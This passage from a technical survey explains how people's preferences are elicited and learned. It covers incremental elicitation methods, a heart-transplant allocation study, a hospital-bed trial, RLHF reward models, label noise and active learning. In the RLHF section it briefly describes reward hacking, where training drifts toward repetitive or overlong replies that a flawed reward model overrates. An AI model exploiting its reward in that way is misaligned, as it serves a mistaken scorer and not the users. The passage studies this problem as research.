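The sieving phase does have such a bound. The researchers adapted it from an algorithm that Cohen-Addad and colleagues introduced in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025). It searches among hypothetical outcomes instead of weights, and it scales every outcome to be a vector of length 1. Of all such vectors, the one a person likes best points in the same direction as their weights, so finding the favourite outcome also finds the weights. The algorithm starts with a grid of outcomes fine enough to include one close to any possible favourite, and then proceeds as follows:

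1. Draw a small random sample of the remaining outcomes and add the best one found so far.
2. Ask the person enough comparisons to sort the sample from best to worst.
3. Delete every outcome that the sorted order shows to be no better than the best in the sample.
4. Repeat until only a few outcomes remain, then find the best of those by direct comparison.

The third step saves most of the questions, because it deletes outcomes the person has never seen. Someone who prefers P4, rated 7 on privacy and 7 on convenience, to P2, rated 10 and 0, will give up 3 points of privacy for 7 points of convenience. Under linear utility, they must also prefer an option rated 4 and 7 to one rated 7 and 0. Combining many such inferences deletes at least half of the remaining outcomes in each round, on average. The expected number of questions is at most on the order of d² log²(1/ε), times a factor that grows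 very slowly. This bound is well above the theoretical minimum.

If 30 cutting-plane questions have not made the weights accurate enough, the hybrid switches to sieving but still uses the earlier answers. It finds the best outcome under the central weights and deletes every outcome that could not beat it under any weights in the consistent set. It applies the same test in every later round, along with the ordinary sieving rule. The hybrid therefore needs at most 30 questions more than the bound for sieving alone, and if all the answers are correct, its estimate is within ε of the true weights.

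### Six simulated objectives

The researchers compared the methods on simulated people with random weights for six objectives. They used 20 sets of weights at each level of accuracy and stopped every run at 250 questions. Random questions did not reach the required accuracy within that limit. Sieving alone took more than 100 questions at the stricter levels, and the cutting-plane method took up to about 50. The hybrid needed fewer questions than either, and fewer than minimax regret, the measure of worst-case loss from the previous section. Attribute-wise binary search needed about as many as the hybrid.

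The comparison with minimax regret is weak evidence of how quickly that method can choose an option from a menu, because the researchers adapted it to recover the weights. They calculated regret over every possible outcome of length 1, where it equals half the squared distance between the estimated and true weights. To reach an accuracy of 0.05, the method therefore had to reduce regret to 0.00125, on a scale where a person's favourite outcome scores 1. With one fixed menu, it might be able to choose an option at a much larger regret.

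To simulate noise, the researchers added a random amount, up to a fixed limit, to the utility of one option before each comparison. Binary search lost the most accuracy as the limit rose, and the hybrid had 30% less error. The researchers therefore chose the hybrid for real people, although binary search was equally fast. A simple binary search discards half the range after each answer, so it cannot recover from an early mistake. The hybrid leaves a small margin around each cut. During sieving, it also limits how far small errors can add up when it combines several answers into one inference.

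Even so, when noise was high, the hybrid's error stayed below 0.35 but was still far from the target of 0.05. The simulated people also made mistakes only when two options were close in utility. Real people sometimes press the wrong button on an easy question, and the test does not show how the hybrid would perform when they do.

### Twenty-six people and forty questions

For the user study, Zilberstein and colleagues sent the survey to members of academic communities. Each question showed two outcomes side by side in ordinary units, such as years, miles and deaths per year, along with the difference between them. Participants could choose either outcome or answer "too close to call", and could add a written explanation.

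The 26 people who finished answered 39.8 questions on average before the algorithm reached an accuracy of 0.05. The number ranged from 17, for a person who needed only the cutting-plane phase, to 74. The average was close to the number expected from the simulations. This doesn't show that the weights were right, because the algorithm's stopping rule relies on the answers being accurate to within a small margin.

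For a better test, the researchers then asked each participant ten more questions, chosen at random. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% without the 12 answers of "too close to call", which an exact weighted sum almost never predicts. Agreement rose to 93.6% when the researchers also counted a prediction as correct if the weights put the rejected outcome ahead by no more than 0.1. Large contradictions were therefore rare, but 93.6% overstates the share of choices that the system could predict.

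Guessing would get about half of these choices right, so the weights captured something about what people wanted. They still missed one clear choice in five, perhaps because people answered inconsistently or didn't use a weighted sum. Repeating some of the earlier questions would have helped to separate these explanations, because no model can predict a person's answers much better than the person can repeat them.

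To look for signs of a more complicated rule, the researchers gave language models the answers and written explanations of the 13 participants who had explained at least one choice.

| Language model | Answers and explanations only | With the learned weights as a guide | Learned weights for clear cases, language model for close ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
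| gpt-6-luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

For the same people, the learned weights alone predicted 82.3% of answers. That is only four more answers out of 130 than the best language model predicted, so the comparison does not establish that the weighted sum is better, but the explanations did not help these models beat it. The test also somewhat favoured the weighted sum. The models were instructed to combine each objective's advantage with how much the person seemed to care about it, which is roughly what a weighted sum does, although the instructions also mentioned possible hard thresholds.

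The makeup of the sample is a more serious limitation. Of the 26 participants, 14 had doctorates, 15 lived in the northeastern United States and 18 described themselves as White. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that 26 is comparable to the number of large transplant centres in the country, but that doesn't make an academic sample representative of those centres, or of patients and donors' families.

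Another 22 people, 46% of everyone who started, quit the survey after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers removed them from the study. The average of 39.8 questions therefore describes only the 26 people who continued until the algorithm finished. If those who found the comparisons confusing or tedious were more likely to quit, a wider group would probably give less consistent answers than the 26 did. The people who quit might also have different weights. For example, someone who cares about only one objective might lose patience with questions about the other five.

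### From individual weights to a transplant policy

The researchers averaged the participants' weights and trained a policy to maximise the resulting utility. They trained it on records from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. The table compares this policy with the current US policy and with a simple policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years.

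| Objective | Average weight (standard deviation) | Current policy | Most life years first | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list without a transplant | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Patients who receive a transplant within a year | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, economically distressed communities | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
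| Transplant rate, biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Average miles a heart travels | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Utility under the average weights | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |
| Competitive ratio | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The competitive ratio divides a policy's utility by the utility of the best allocation possible with full knowledge of the future. The current policy reaches 0.66 and the trained policy 0.95. Both figures rely on the utility function that the researchers obtained from these 26 people, so they measure how well each policy serves that function, not whether the function represents what the public wants.

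The table also suggests that the weights matter little in the choice between the trained policy and the current one. The trained policy does better on every objective except distance, so most plausible weights would favour it, and finding that out did not require 40 questions. The weights matter more in the choice between the trained policy and the one that puts life years first, because the trained policy gives up a small amount of life gained in return for higher transplant rates in the two disadvantaged groups. Under the average weights, this raises the competitive ratio by only 0.03, but the difference would be larger under the weights of people who cared more about fairness.

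Averaging also introduces a sampling error that asking each person more questions would barely reduce. The weight on life years had a standard deviation of 0.17 across the 26 participants, so the standard error of the average would be about 0.03 even if they had been a random sample of a larger community. Asking more people would reduce this error.

A system that only needs the average utility of each option across a group can ask each person much less. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) shows that one question per person is enough to estimate this average for any option, provided enough people answer. The number needed is on the order of d/ε², where d is the number of values and ε is the error, multiplied by a factor that depends on how certain the result must be. With six values and an error of 0.05, d/ε² is 2,400, and halving the error takes four times as many people. The system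 doesn't learn any individual's weights, so it can't use the answers to make a choice for one person. Maximising average utility can also lead to very unequal results when people's preferences differ widely.

### A trial with ten questions

The heart study compared the chosen questions with random ones only in simulation. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) made that comparison with real people in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. They recruited 250 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and asked them to imagine working in a hospital in May 2020. The workers compared policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients should get a critical-care bed when there weren't enough.

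The researchers generated 25 policies at random and simulated them with British data. Each policy had 16 features, including the total years of life saved and, for each of six age groups, the chances of getting a bed and of surviving. Participants saw 14 of these. The researchers hid the other two, which measured inequality between age groups, because they were hard to interpret.

Each participant answered ten questions chosen by an algorithm and ten chosen at random. The algorithm picks each question to raise the utility it can guarantee in the worst case, with some allowance for inconsistent answers. About half the participants answered the algorithm's questions first. Between the two sets, participants solved three short puzzles meant to clear their minds and reveal anyone who was not paying attention. The researchers had worked out the best next question for every possible series of answers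 in advance, so that delays would not reveal which questions the algorithm had chosen.

The system then made one recommendation from each set of ten answers, using the same cautious rule for both. In the final question, participants chose between the two recommended policies without knowing which was which. This is a strong test because it measures whether the recommendation is better, which is what a user would care about, without requiring anyone to know the participants' true weights.

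After removing careless or repeated responses, Johnston and colleagues had 193 participants. About 20% of them had no preference in the final question, in some cases because both sets of answers had led to the same policy. Of the 155 with a preference, 94 favoured the policy from the chosen questions and 61 the policy from the random ones. They describe this difference of 33 people as a 21% advantage. The difference is statistically significant, and they found no sign that it depended on which set of questions came first or which side of the screen a policy appeared on.

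Choosing the questions helped, but 39% of those with a preference chose the recommendation that came from random questions. Some of them may have made a mistake in this final question, which is as open to error as any other. Ten questions is also very few for 16 features. By the counting argument above, halving the range of all 15 unknown weights once would take 15 yes-or-no answers. Picking one of 25 policies is a much smaller task, and five well-chosen answers could in principle be enough. In practice, the available questions may not divide the policies evenly, and the algorithm has to allow for inconsistent answers.

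The trial was easier on its participants than the heart study. The workers took 6.5 minutes on average to make all 21 comparisons and received $2.50 for finishing. However, the final question only had them compare two recommendations. Many may have preferred one of the other 23 policies to both, and finding out would have required them to rank all the policies.

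## How does large-scale preference collection for reward models differ?

The heart-transplant and hospital-bed studies needed few questions because every option came with ratings. Chatbot replies, such as two answers to a grieving user, don't come with scores for warmth or tact, and nobody could list in advance every quality that readers will care about. A reward model has to learn those qualities from people's comparisons of replies. These comparisons usually come from thousands of people and are all used to train the same network.

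### From comparisons to a trained system

Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from examples written by people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual steps:

1. Give the model a prompt and sample two or more replies, sometimes from several models.
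2. Ask a person which reply is better, and repeat this for many prompts and many people.
3. Fit a reward model that scores the preferred replies above the rejected ones.
4. Train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry formula. Write q for a prompt, a for the reply the person preferred, b for the one they rejected and r for the reward model's score. With N comparisons, training looks for the network that minimises this loss:

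L(r) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log σ(r(qᵢ, aᵢ) − r(qᵢ, bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

σ gives the probability of the answer that the person gave, so minimising the loss maximises the likelihood of all the answers together. A pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the preferred reply leads by 2 points, 0.69 if the two replies tie, and 2.13 if the rejected reply leads by 2 points. The pairs that the network gets most wrong therefore have the most influence on training. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every reply leaves it unchanged, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

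The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. If developers trained only this layer, the result would be a weighted sum, as in linear utility, but the ratings would be numbers computed inside the network (768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3), none of which corresponds to a named value such as privacy. Training usually adjusts the whole network, so these numbers change too, and nobody can tell from the resulting weights how much privacy counts.

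In the fourth step, the language model learns to maximise

average score − τ × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of replies have moved, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Without this penalty, training could drift towards replies that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Researchers call this reward hacking. Liu and colleagues give repetitive and overlong replies as examples, and note that these may have been rare or absent in the original comparisons. A reward model can therefore predict people's choices well on ordinary replies and still be a poor guide for training.

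Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which combines the last two steps by training the language model directly on the comparisons. It usually makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

### How many comparisons, and from whom?

In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions judged 40,476 pairs of replies. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale from "much better" for one reply to "much better" for the other. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience in software engineering to judge code.

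*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a larger dataset built by researchers at Meta. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a median of 67 comparisons per annotator. Earlier datasets often relied on far fewer people. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, from 2022, contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, an average of about 1,470 each.

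Some projects cannot count their annotators. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 volunteers had cast more than 250,000 votes on the French government website of the same name. The site does not require accounts, so researchers cannot check whether someone who returns months later still answers the same way.

Agreement rates depend heavily on which data researchers remove before measuring them. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890. This measure counts large disagreements more than small ones, with 0 being the agreement expected by chance and 1 being perfect agreement. Before calculating it, they kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. They give this filtering as one reason for the high figure.

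Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, show how much filtering can raise measured agreement. They had 33 graduate students relabel 720 pairs from the Anthropic data, with two students per pair. The two students gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs and chose opposite replies on 19%. On the rest, only one had a preference. Weighted kappa, which here also counted the strength of preference, was 0.43 for all pairs and rose to 0.72 when the researchers left out the roughly one in eight pairs with the largest disagreements. The students had deliberately vague instructions, so trained specialists would probably agree more often.

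The same students also rated each reply separately, and agreed about as well as they did when comparing. The study found no evidence that comparing two replies gives more reliable labels than rating them one at a time, though comparing them may be easier than writing a good reply.

### What people still need to judge

Developers can now get rewards without human comparisons. A program can check the answer to a maths problem or run tests on code, so developers can train a system on these tasks without a reward model. For other tasks, a language model can compare the replies in place of a human annotator. Liu and colleagues report that AI feedback has matched human feedback on some summarisation and dialogue tasks at much lower cost.

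People remain most useful where no program can check the answer. Lambert's course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the example of choosing the better of two poems about a goldfish. He says a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and that much of the first batches is thrown away. Even so, Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data. Wang's team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model fitted to their own human labels, and the Llama model's score on a test of 500 difficult prompts rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

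People can also check AI judges, whose agreement can be misleading. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among people on 300 samples and more than 90% among language models. The models may agree more only because they share the same biases. If they all favour a confident tone, adding another AI judge will not correct the result.

### The two approaches side by side

| | Incremental elicitation | Reward modelling |
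|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences it learns | Usually one person's | Usually those of all the annotators, pooled |
| Unknown numbers | One fewer than the number of values, so five in the heart study | Thousands in the last layer, millions or billions in the whole network |
| Questions per person | Ten chosen questions in the hospital-bed trial, about 40 in the heart study | A median of 67 in Community Alignment, an average of about 1,470 in HH-RLHF |
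| How it chooses questions | From the answers so far | Mostly by sampling replies in advance, though active learning can select the most useful pairs |
| What ends collection | A stopping rule or a cap on questions | A budget or a target size |
| What it guarantees | A limit on the loss, if the answers are accurate and utility has the assumed form | Normally no limit on the loss, only a measured accuracy on comparisons kept out of training |
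| How errors show | Often not at all, because the questions may leave no room for a contradiction | Random errors as smaller score gaps, shared errors as skewed behaviour in the trained system |

Large-scale preference collection differs more in how it uses the answers than in how many questions it asks each person, despite the larger total. In the heart study, 40 answers were enough to estimate one person's six weights, whereas in Community Alignment a person's 67 answers are a tiny part of the evidence for a model that will serve everyone.

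### Why minimax regret does not carry over to texts

Developers could use minimax regret to measure how much a user could still lose and to decide when to stop collecting comparisons. The number of options is an obvious obstacle: a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 pieces. But size alone need not rule out the calculation, since Boutilier and colleagues handled nearly 62 billion car rentals without listing them. Each rental was a combination of known attributes whose utilities added up, so a solver could find the worst rival exactly.

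A reward model computes its score from the whole text through many nonlinear layers, so no practical solver is guaranteed to find the worst rival among all texts. Developers can generate and score many candidates, but if the worst rival is not among them, the regret they calculate may be too low and is no longer a worst-case limit.

Linear programming also can't search the consistent set if training can change every layer of the network, because the settings that agree with the answers no longer form a flat-sided shape.

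Fixing every layer except the last would restore the flat sides, but the guarantee might still be useless. Suppose the last layer has 4,096 weights, as it would in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, and people have made 1,000 comparisons. The weights could still change in at least 3,096 independent directions without affecting the predicted answer to any of those comparisons. If two texts differ along one of these directions, the answers so far put no limit on how much better one might be than the other. With 40,000 comparisons, the set of weights consistent with every answer is more likely to be empty, because people contradict one another.

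Developers could calculate minimax regret for a short list of replies to one prompt, but even a correct result would not apply to replies outside the list or to other prompts, which have their own possible replies. Liu and colleagues describe more practical precautions, such as averaging the scores of several reward models or lowering a score where the estimate is uncertain. These make training less likely to exploit one model's mistakes, but do not by themselves limit how much a user could lose.

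### How volume reduces random error

Suppose five people judge the same pair, each has a 25% chance of picking the worse reply, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong if at least three of them are wrong, which has probability

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.10.

Five labels therefore cut the error rate from 25% to about 10%. Three labels would cut it to 16%, and eleven to 3%.

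Reward modelling can get a similar benefit from labelling many different pairs once each, because they all help to train the same network. Suppose people would choose a certain kind of reply 90% of the time, but a random 25% of all labels are reversed. That kind of reply still wins 70% of its comparisons, but its lead over an even split falls from 40 to 20 percentage points. Detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many labels. If a random half of all labels were reversed, every kind of reply would win about half its comparisons, and extra labels would not help.

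*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this kind of noise in a simulation with 300,000 comparisons. Random errors drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula changed 33.6% of the labels. The results still followed the trend found with perfect labels, but slightly less closely. The researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out.

### Why shared bias and disagreement remain

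The majority calculation works only if each label is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose readers tend to favour longer replies, and each has a 60% chance of picking the longer reply when the shorter one is better. A majority of five is then wrong 68% of the time and a majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time, so extra labels make the wrong answer look more certain.

Careful annotation does not necessarily prevent this. Wang and colleagues tested a reward model trained on their English and code labels. It scored the correct reply higher 84.6% of the time when both replies were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect reply was longer. A second reward model, which started from the same network but learned from the multilingual labels, fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The difference therefore seems to come from the training data, even though the annotators of the English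 and code pairs agreed with one another slightly more than the multilingual annotators did.

People may also be judging something other than what the developer has in mind. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels contradicted the programmed reward 60% and 55% of the time in two datasets for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen. The researchers call this noise, but random answers would contradict the reward only half the time. If the annotators consistently looked for something the programmed reward ignored, collecting more of their answers would not help recover that reward.

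People's answers can differ because their values differ, even when nobody makes a mistake. In the four-policy example, suppose 60% of people have a privacy weight of 0.6, 40% have a weight of 0.9, and all of them answer accurately. When asked to choose between P4 and P2, 60% pick P4. A Bradley-Terry model with a single weight fits this result best at w = 0.66, which is nobody's weight, and asking more people would not correct it. At that weight, the model ranks P4 first for everyone, although the 40% who care more about privacy would be 2 points better off with P2.

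People often disagree in this way when they judge AI replies. When Zhang and colleagues showed replies expressing different values to 15,000 people in five countries, preferences varied widely within every country. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) examined about 136,000 votes from LMArena, a public website where people compare language models. For some pairs of models, the preferred one depended on the language of the prompt.

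Sampling can hide such differences before anyone answers. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies to the same prompt from an ordinary language model, on average 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. People who want such a reply cannot express that preference if every option is secular. Asking the model for four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%.

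Filtering can also hide disagreement. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs on which annotators differed widely, which may have removed careless answers but also pairs on which people want different things. Some newer reward models instead estimate separate preferences for individuals or groups. This requires enough information about each individual or group, which brings back the problem of learning a person's preferences from a limited number of answers.

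### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect of wrong labels by randomly reversing 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels on 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF. Wu trained two kinds of network, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, then tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% reversed, the smaller network still got more than 61% of the test pairs right, and it fell to the level of guessing only at 50%. The average score gap between preferred and rejected replies shrank much faster, halving with about 16% of labels wrong for the smaller network and about 33% for the larger one.

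When labels are noisy, a correct Bradley-Terry fit should shrink the gap between scores somewhat, though Wu treats the shrinkage as damage that accuracy tests miss. If people choose a reply 95% of the time, the fitted gap is 2.9 points. After 16% of labels are reversed at random, the reply appears to be chosen 81% of the time and the gap falls to 1.4, but the same reply still scores higher. In training, halving every score has the same effect as doubling τ, which a developer can adjust.

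Changes in the order of replies are harder to correct. When Wu reversed a random 30% of labels, the smaller network ordered 20% of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. This rose to 40% when Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the closest scores. Real mistakes are probably concentrated in close pairs too, but an unsure person still picks the better reply about half the time. Reversing every label in the group is therefore harsher than ordinary uncertainty and more like a shared bias.

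*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a milder test that replaced some of the original labels with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them random and 75.7% with half random. About half of random labels still indicate the preferred response, so making half the labels random is closer to reversing 25% of them than 50%.

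Wu also tested how well the reward models chose replies. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 replies and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then judged the picks. When 50% of the labels were reversed, which leaves no information in them, the picks were no better than random. But every damaged reward model gave its picks higher scores as the number of replies grew, so its own scores did not reveal the problem. No people judged the picks, so the test does not show how much worse readers would have found them.

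The original labels contain errors too. In a separate study by Wu, 50 people agreed with only 56% of the HH-RLHF labels they were shown. If 20% of the labels were already wrong, reversing a random 10% would raise the share of wrong labels to 26%.

Asking annotators to explain their choices may not reveal such mistakes. Wu's participants each made 20 comparisons. After four of them, the website presented the rejected reply as the participant's choice and asked why they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. Errors can also enter the data after people or AI judges have finished rating. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-generated ratings, that went undiscovered for months. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples.

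## Can reward models be learned from fewer questions?

Developers usually pick the pairs of replies for a reward model before collecting any comparisons, so people spend some of their time on pairs whose result the model could already predict. Active learning means choosing which items people label so that the model learns as much as possible from each label. As in incremental elicitation, earlier answers help determine the next question. Most systems would have to do this in batches, since retraining after every answer would keep annotators waiting. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, update their model after every 50 answers.

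### Which pair should people compare next?

One simple rule is to train several reward models on the same labels, then ask about the pairs on which their predictions differ most. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) point out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* that Christiano and colleagues used this rule in their 2017 work on RLHF and found that it made results worse on some tasks.

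Expected information gain is a more exact measure. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, calculate it from a sample of reward models that all fit the answers so far:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction).

H is entropy in bits, which is 1 for a 50% prediction and 0 for a certain one. Suppose half of the models give the first reply a 95% chance of winning and the other half give it 5%. The average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The information gain from the question is the difference, 0.71 bits. If every model predicts 50%, meaning that the person has no clear preference, the average is the same but the gain is zero, because either answer would fit all the models equally well.

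D-optimal design, a standard method from statistics, looks for the comparison that most reduces uncertainty about all the weights together. It is easiest to apply when only the last layer of the network can change, so that the score is a weighted sum. The weights then probably lie in a region shaped like a stretched ball. If s is the standard error of the predicted score gap between two replies, and p is the predicted chance that the first one wins, one more comparison divides the volume of this region by

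√(1 + p(1 − p)s²).

For a pair with p = 0.5 and s = 2, the volume shrinks by a factor of √2, or 29%. With s = 0.2, it shrinks by only 0.5%.

Zhao and Jun object that a large uncertainty may not matter. If a reward model only has to say which of two replies is better, it can be very unsure about the size of the gap and still know its direction. They therefore ask about the pair with the largest value of

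margin of error − |estimated gap|.

A positive value means that the plausible range for the gap includes zero, so either reply could be the better one. Here are three invented pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Plausible range | Margin of error minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 to 4.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 | −0.05 |

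D-optimal design would select pair A, where the uncertainty is largest. Uncertainty sampling, another common rule, would select C, where the estimated gap is smallest. Zhao and Jun's rule selects B, the only pair whose better reply is still in doubt.

The difference can be large. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and answers about one pair give no information about the others. The gap is 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. A rule based only on the margin of error keeps asking about all 100 pairs until the hardest is settled, which takes on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 answers. Zhao and Jun's rule stops asking about the easy pairs and needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the totals grow rather than the actual counts.

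Close calls may be the best questions for training an accurate reward model but not for producing good training examples for a language model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) proposes two methods that instead select pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, on the hypothesis that a language model learns more from a clear contrast.

A system can also take pairs of replies as they arrive and ask about a pair only when its uncertainty passes a threshold. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, prove that this can keep the number of questions below a limit on the order of d²/Δ², however many pairs arrive. Here d is the number of unknown weights and Δ is the smallest gap in reward between the best reply to a prompt and any worse one. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the right threshold depends on Δ, which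 a developer would not normally know.

### How many labels does this save?

Ji and colleagues tested a practical version on a language model with 7 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization. Their system requests a label only when the two replies' scores differ by less than a threshold. At a threshold of 1.5, these are the pairs where the model's predicted chance that the labeller will prefer the higher-scoring reply is below 82%. For the remaining pairs, the system trains on the model's own prediction as if it were a label. The test results below are averages over six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

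| Training | Labels requested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| Labels for every pair, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Labels for every pair | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Threshold of 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 |
| Threshold of 1.3 | 24,000 | 58.59 |
| Threshold of 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Threshold of 1.8 | 43,000 | 58.80 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that their threshold method, using about half the labels, does better than ordinary training. However, ordinary training lost only 0.06 points when they stopped it at 35,700 labels, so a developer could have saved nearly as many labels by stopping early. The threshold method's higher score also comes entirely from one test, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five tests, the method averaged 0.31 points less than full training.

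It is also unclear how much the choice of questions contributed. When the researchers left out the pairs the model was confident about, instead of training it on its own predictions for them, the average fell to about 58.5, even with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. Training on its own predictions may have helped the model more than well-chosen questions did. The risk is that when the model is confident and wrong, it trains on its own mistake and no person labels that pair.

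Ji and colleagues describe the stored labels as human. But UltraFeedback, the dataset behind the original version of this model, has ratings from GPT-4, so the answers were probably simulated.

Cercola and colleagues also simulated answers, using another reward model. Their system first uses a Laplace approximation to estimate how far the last layer's weights could move without making the model fit the labels much worse. It then draws one plausible set of weights and finds the reply that scores highest under them. Finally, it picks a rival, which may be another strong reply, the reply whose chance of winning is most uncertain, or a compromise between the two. This resembles asking about the recommendation and its worst rival, but the rival comes from a handful of generated replies and carries no guarantee.

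With 1,400 comparisons, the researchers' best setting predicted 59.7% of test answers, against 56.1% for pairs sampled in the usual way. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. The smaller experiment averaged three runs, but the larger one was a single run, in which ordinary sampling did slightly worse than before despite having more than twice as many labels. Some of the wider gap may therefore be chance. All five settings the researchers tried beat ordinary sampling in both experiments, though a different one came first in each. The language model had only 70 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models that developers now train.

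Zhou and Biyik studied a different kind of reward model, which scores the movements of simulated robots and other agents. Their method, PreferenceEKF, compresses the model's weights into 200 numbers. After each answer, it updates those numbers and their uncertainty using a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing estimate. It learned each of 12 tasks from 8 initial comparisons and 60 more. The answers were simulated, and roughly 5 to 15% were wrong.

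PreferenceEKF learned significantly faster than three of the four rival methods when every method chose its own questions, and about as fast as the fourth. But choosing questions did not significantly improve its results over random ones (p = 0.077), so its advantage seems to come mostly from how it learns from each answer. Choosing questions helped most for a group of five separately trained networks, which had learned much less from random questions.

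Zhou and Biyik then repeated the comparison with stored answers from real people. None of the five methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones. The researchers suspect that the annotators wanted different things, whereas their method assumes a single set of preferences. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by learning from one annotator at a time.

Zhao and Jun had more success with human labels. They used the stored answers in HH-RLHF, kept a small language model fixed and trained only a final layer on top of it. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on questions chosen by their rule predicted held-out answers more accurately than those trained on questions chosen at random or by four other rules. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up later. When the trained models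 picked the best of eight replies, two larger reward models also gave higher scores to the picks of models trained with Zhao and Jun's rule, though some of the differences could be due to chance. They do not say how many labels their rule saves at a given accuracy.

For language models that generate new replies during training, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection. The study suggests this is because the models had already learned a great deal in their original training, and because their own replies form such a rich pool that a random pair is usually informative. It tested only one selection strategy and no model above 7 billion parameters. Stronger models might leave even less room for improvement, but these experiments don't show whether they do.

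There is some evidence that active learning helps when a small part of the network has to learn from a fixed pool of pairs, but little that it helps elsewhere. In the hospital-bed trial, people answered the chosen questions themselves, but in the experiments by Ji, Cercola, Zhou, Zhao and their colleagues, no one answered new questions as the algorithm chose them. A rule that looks for close calls also gives annotators harder work than random sampling does, and experiments with stored labels don't measure this added difficulty.

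### A few weights for each person

A developer can further reduce the number of questions a new person must answer by splitting the learning into two steps. First, a network learns which features of a reply matter from comparisons made by a large group of people. The new person then answers a few questions, and their answers only have to show how much each feature matters to them.

*LoRe* (2025) is one such method. Write q for the prompt and a for the reply, as before, and f₁ to f_K for the learned features. The reward for person u is

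r_u(q, a) = w_u1 f₁(q, a) + w_u2 f₂(q, a) + … + w_uK f_K(q, a).

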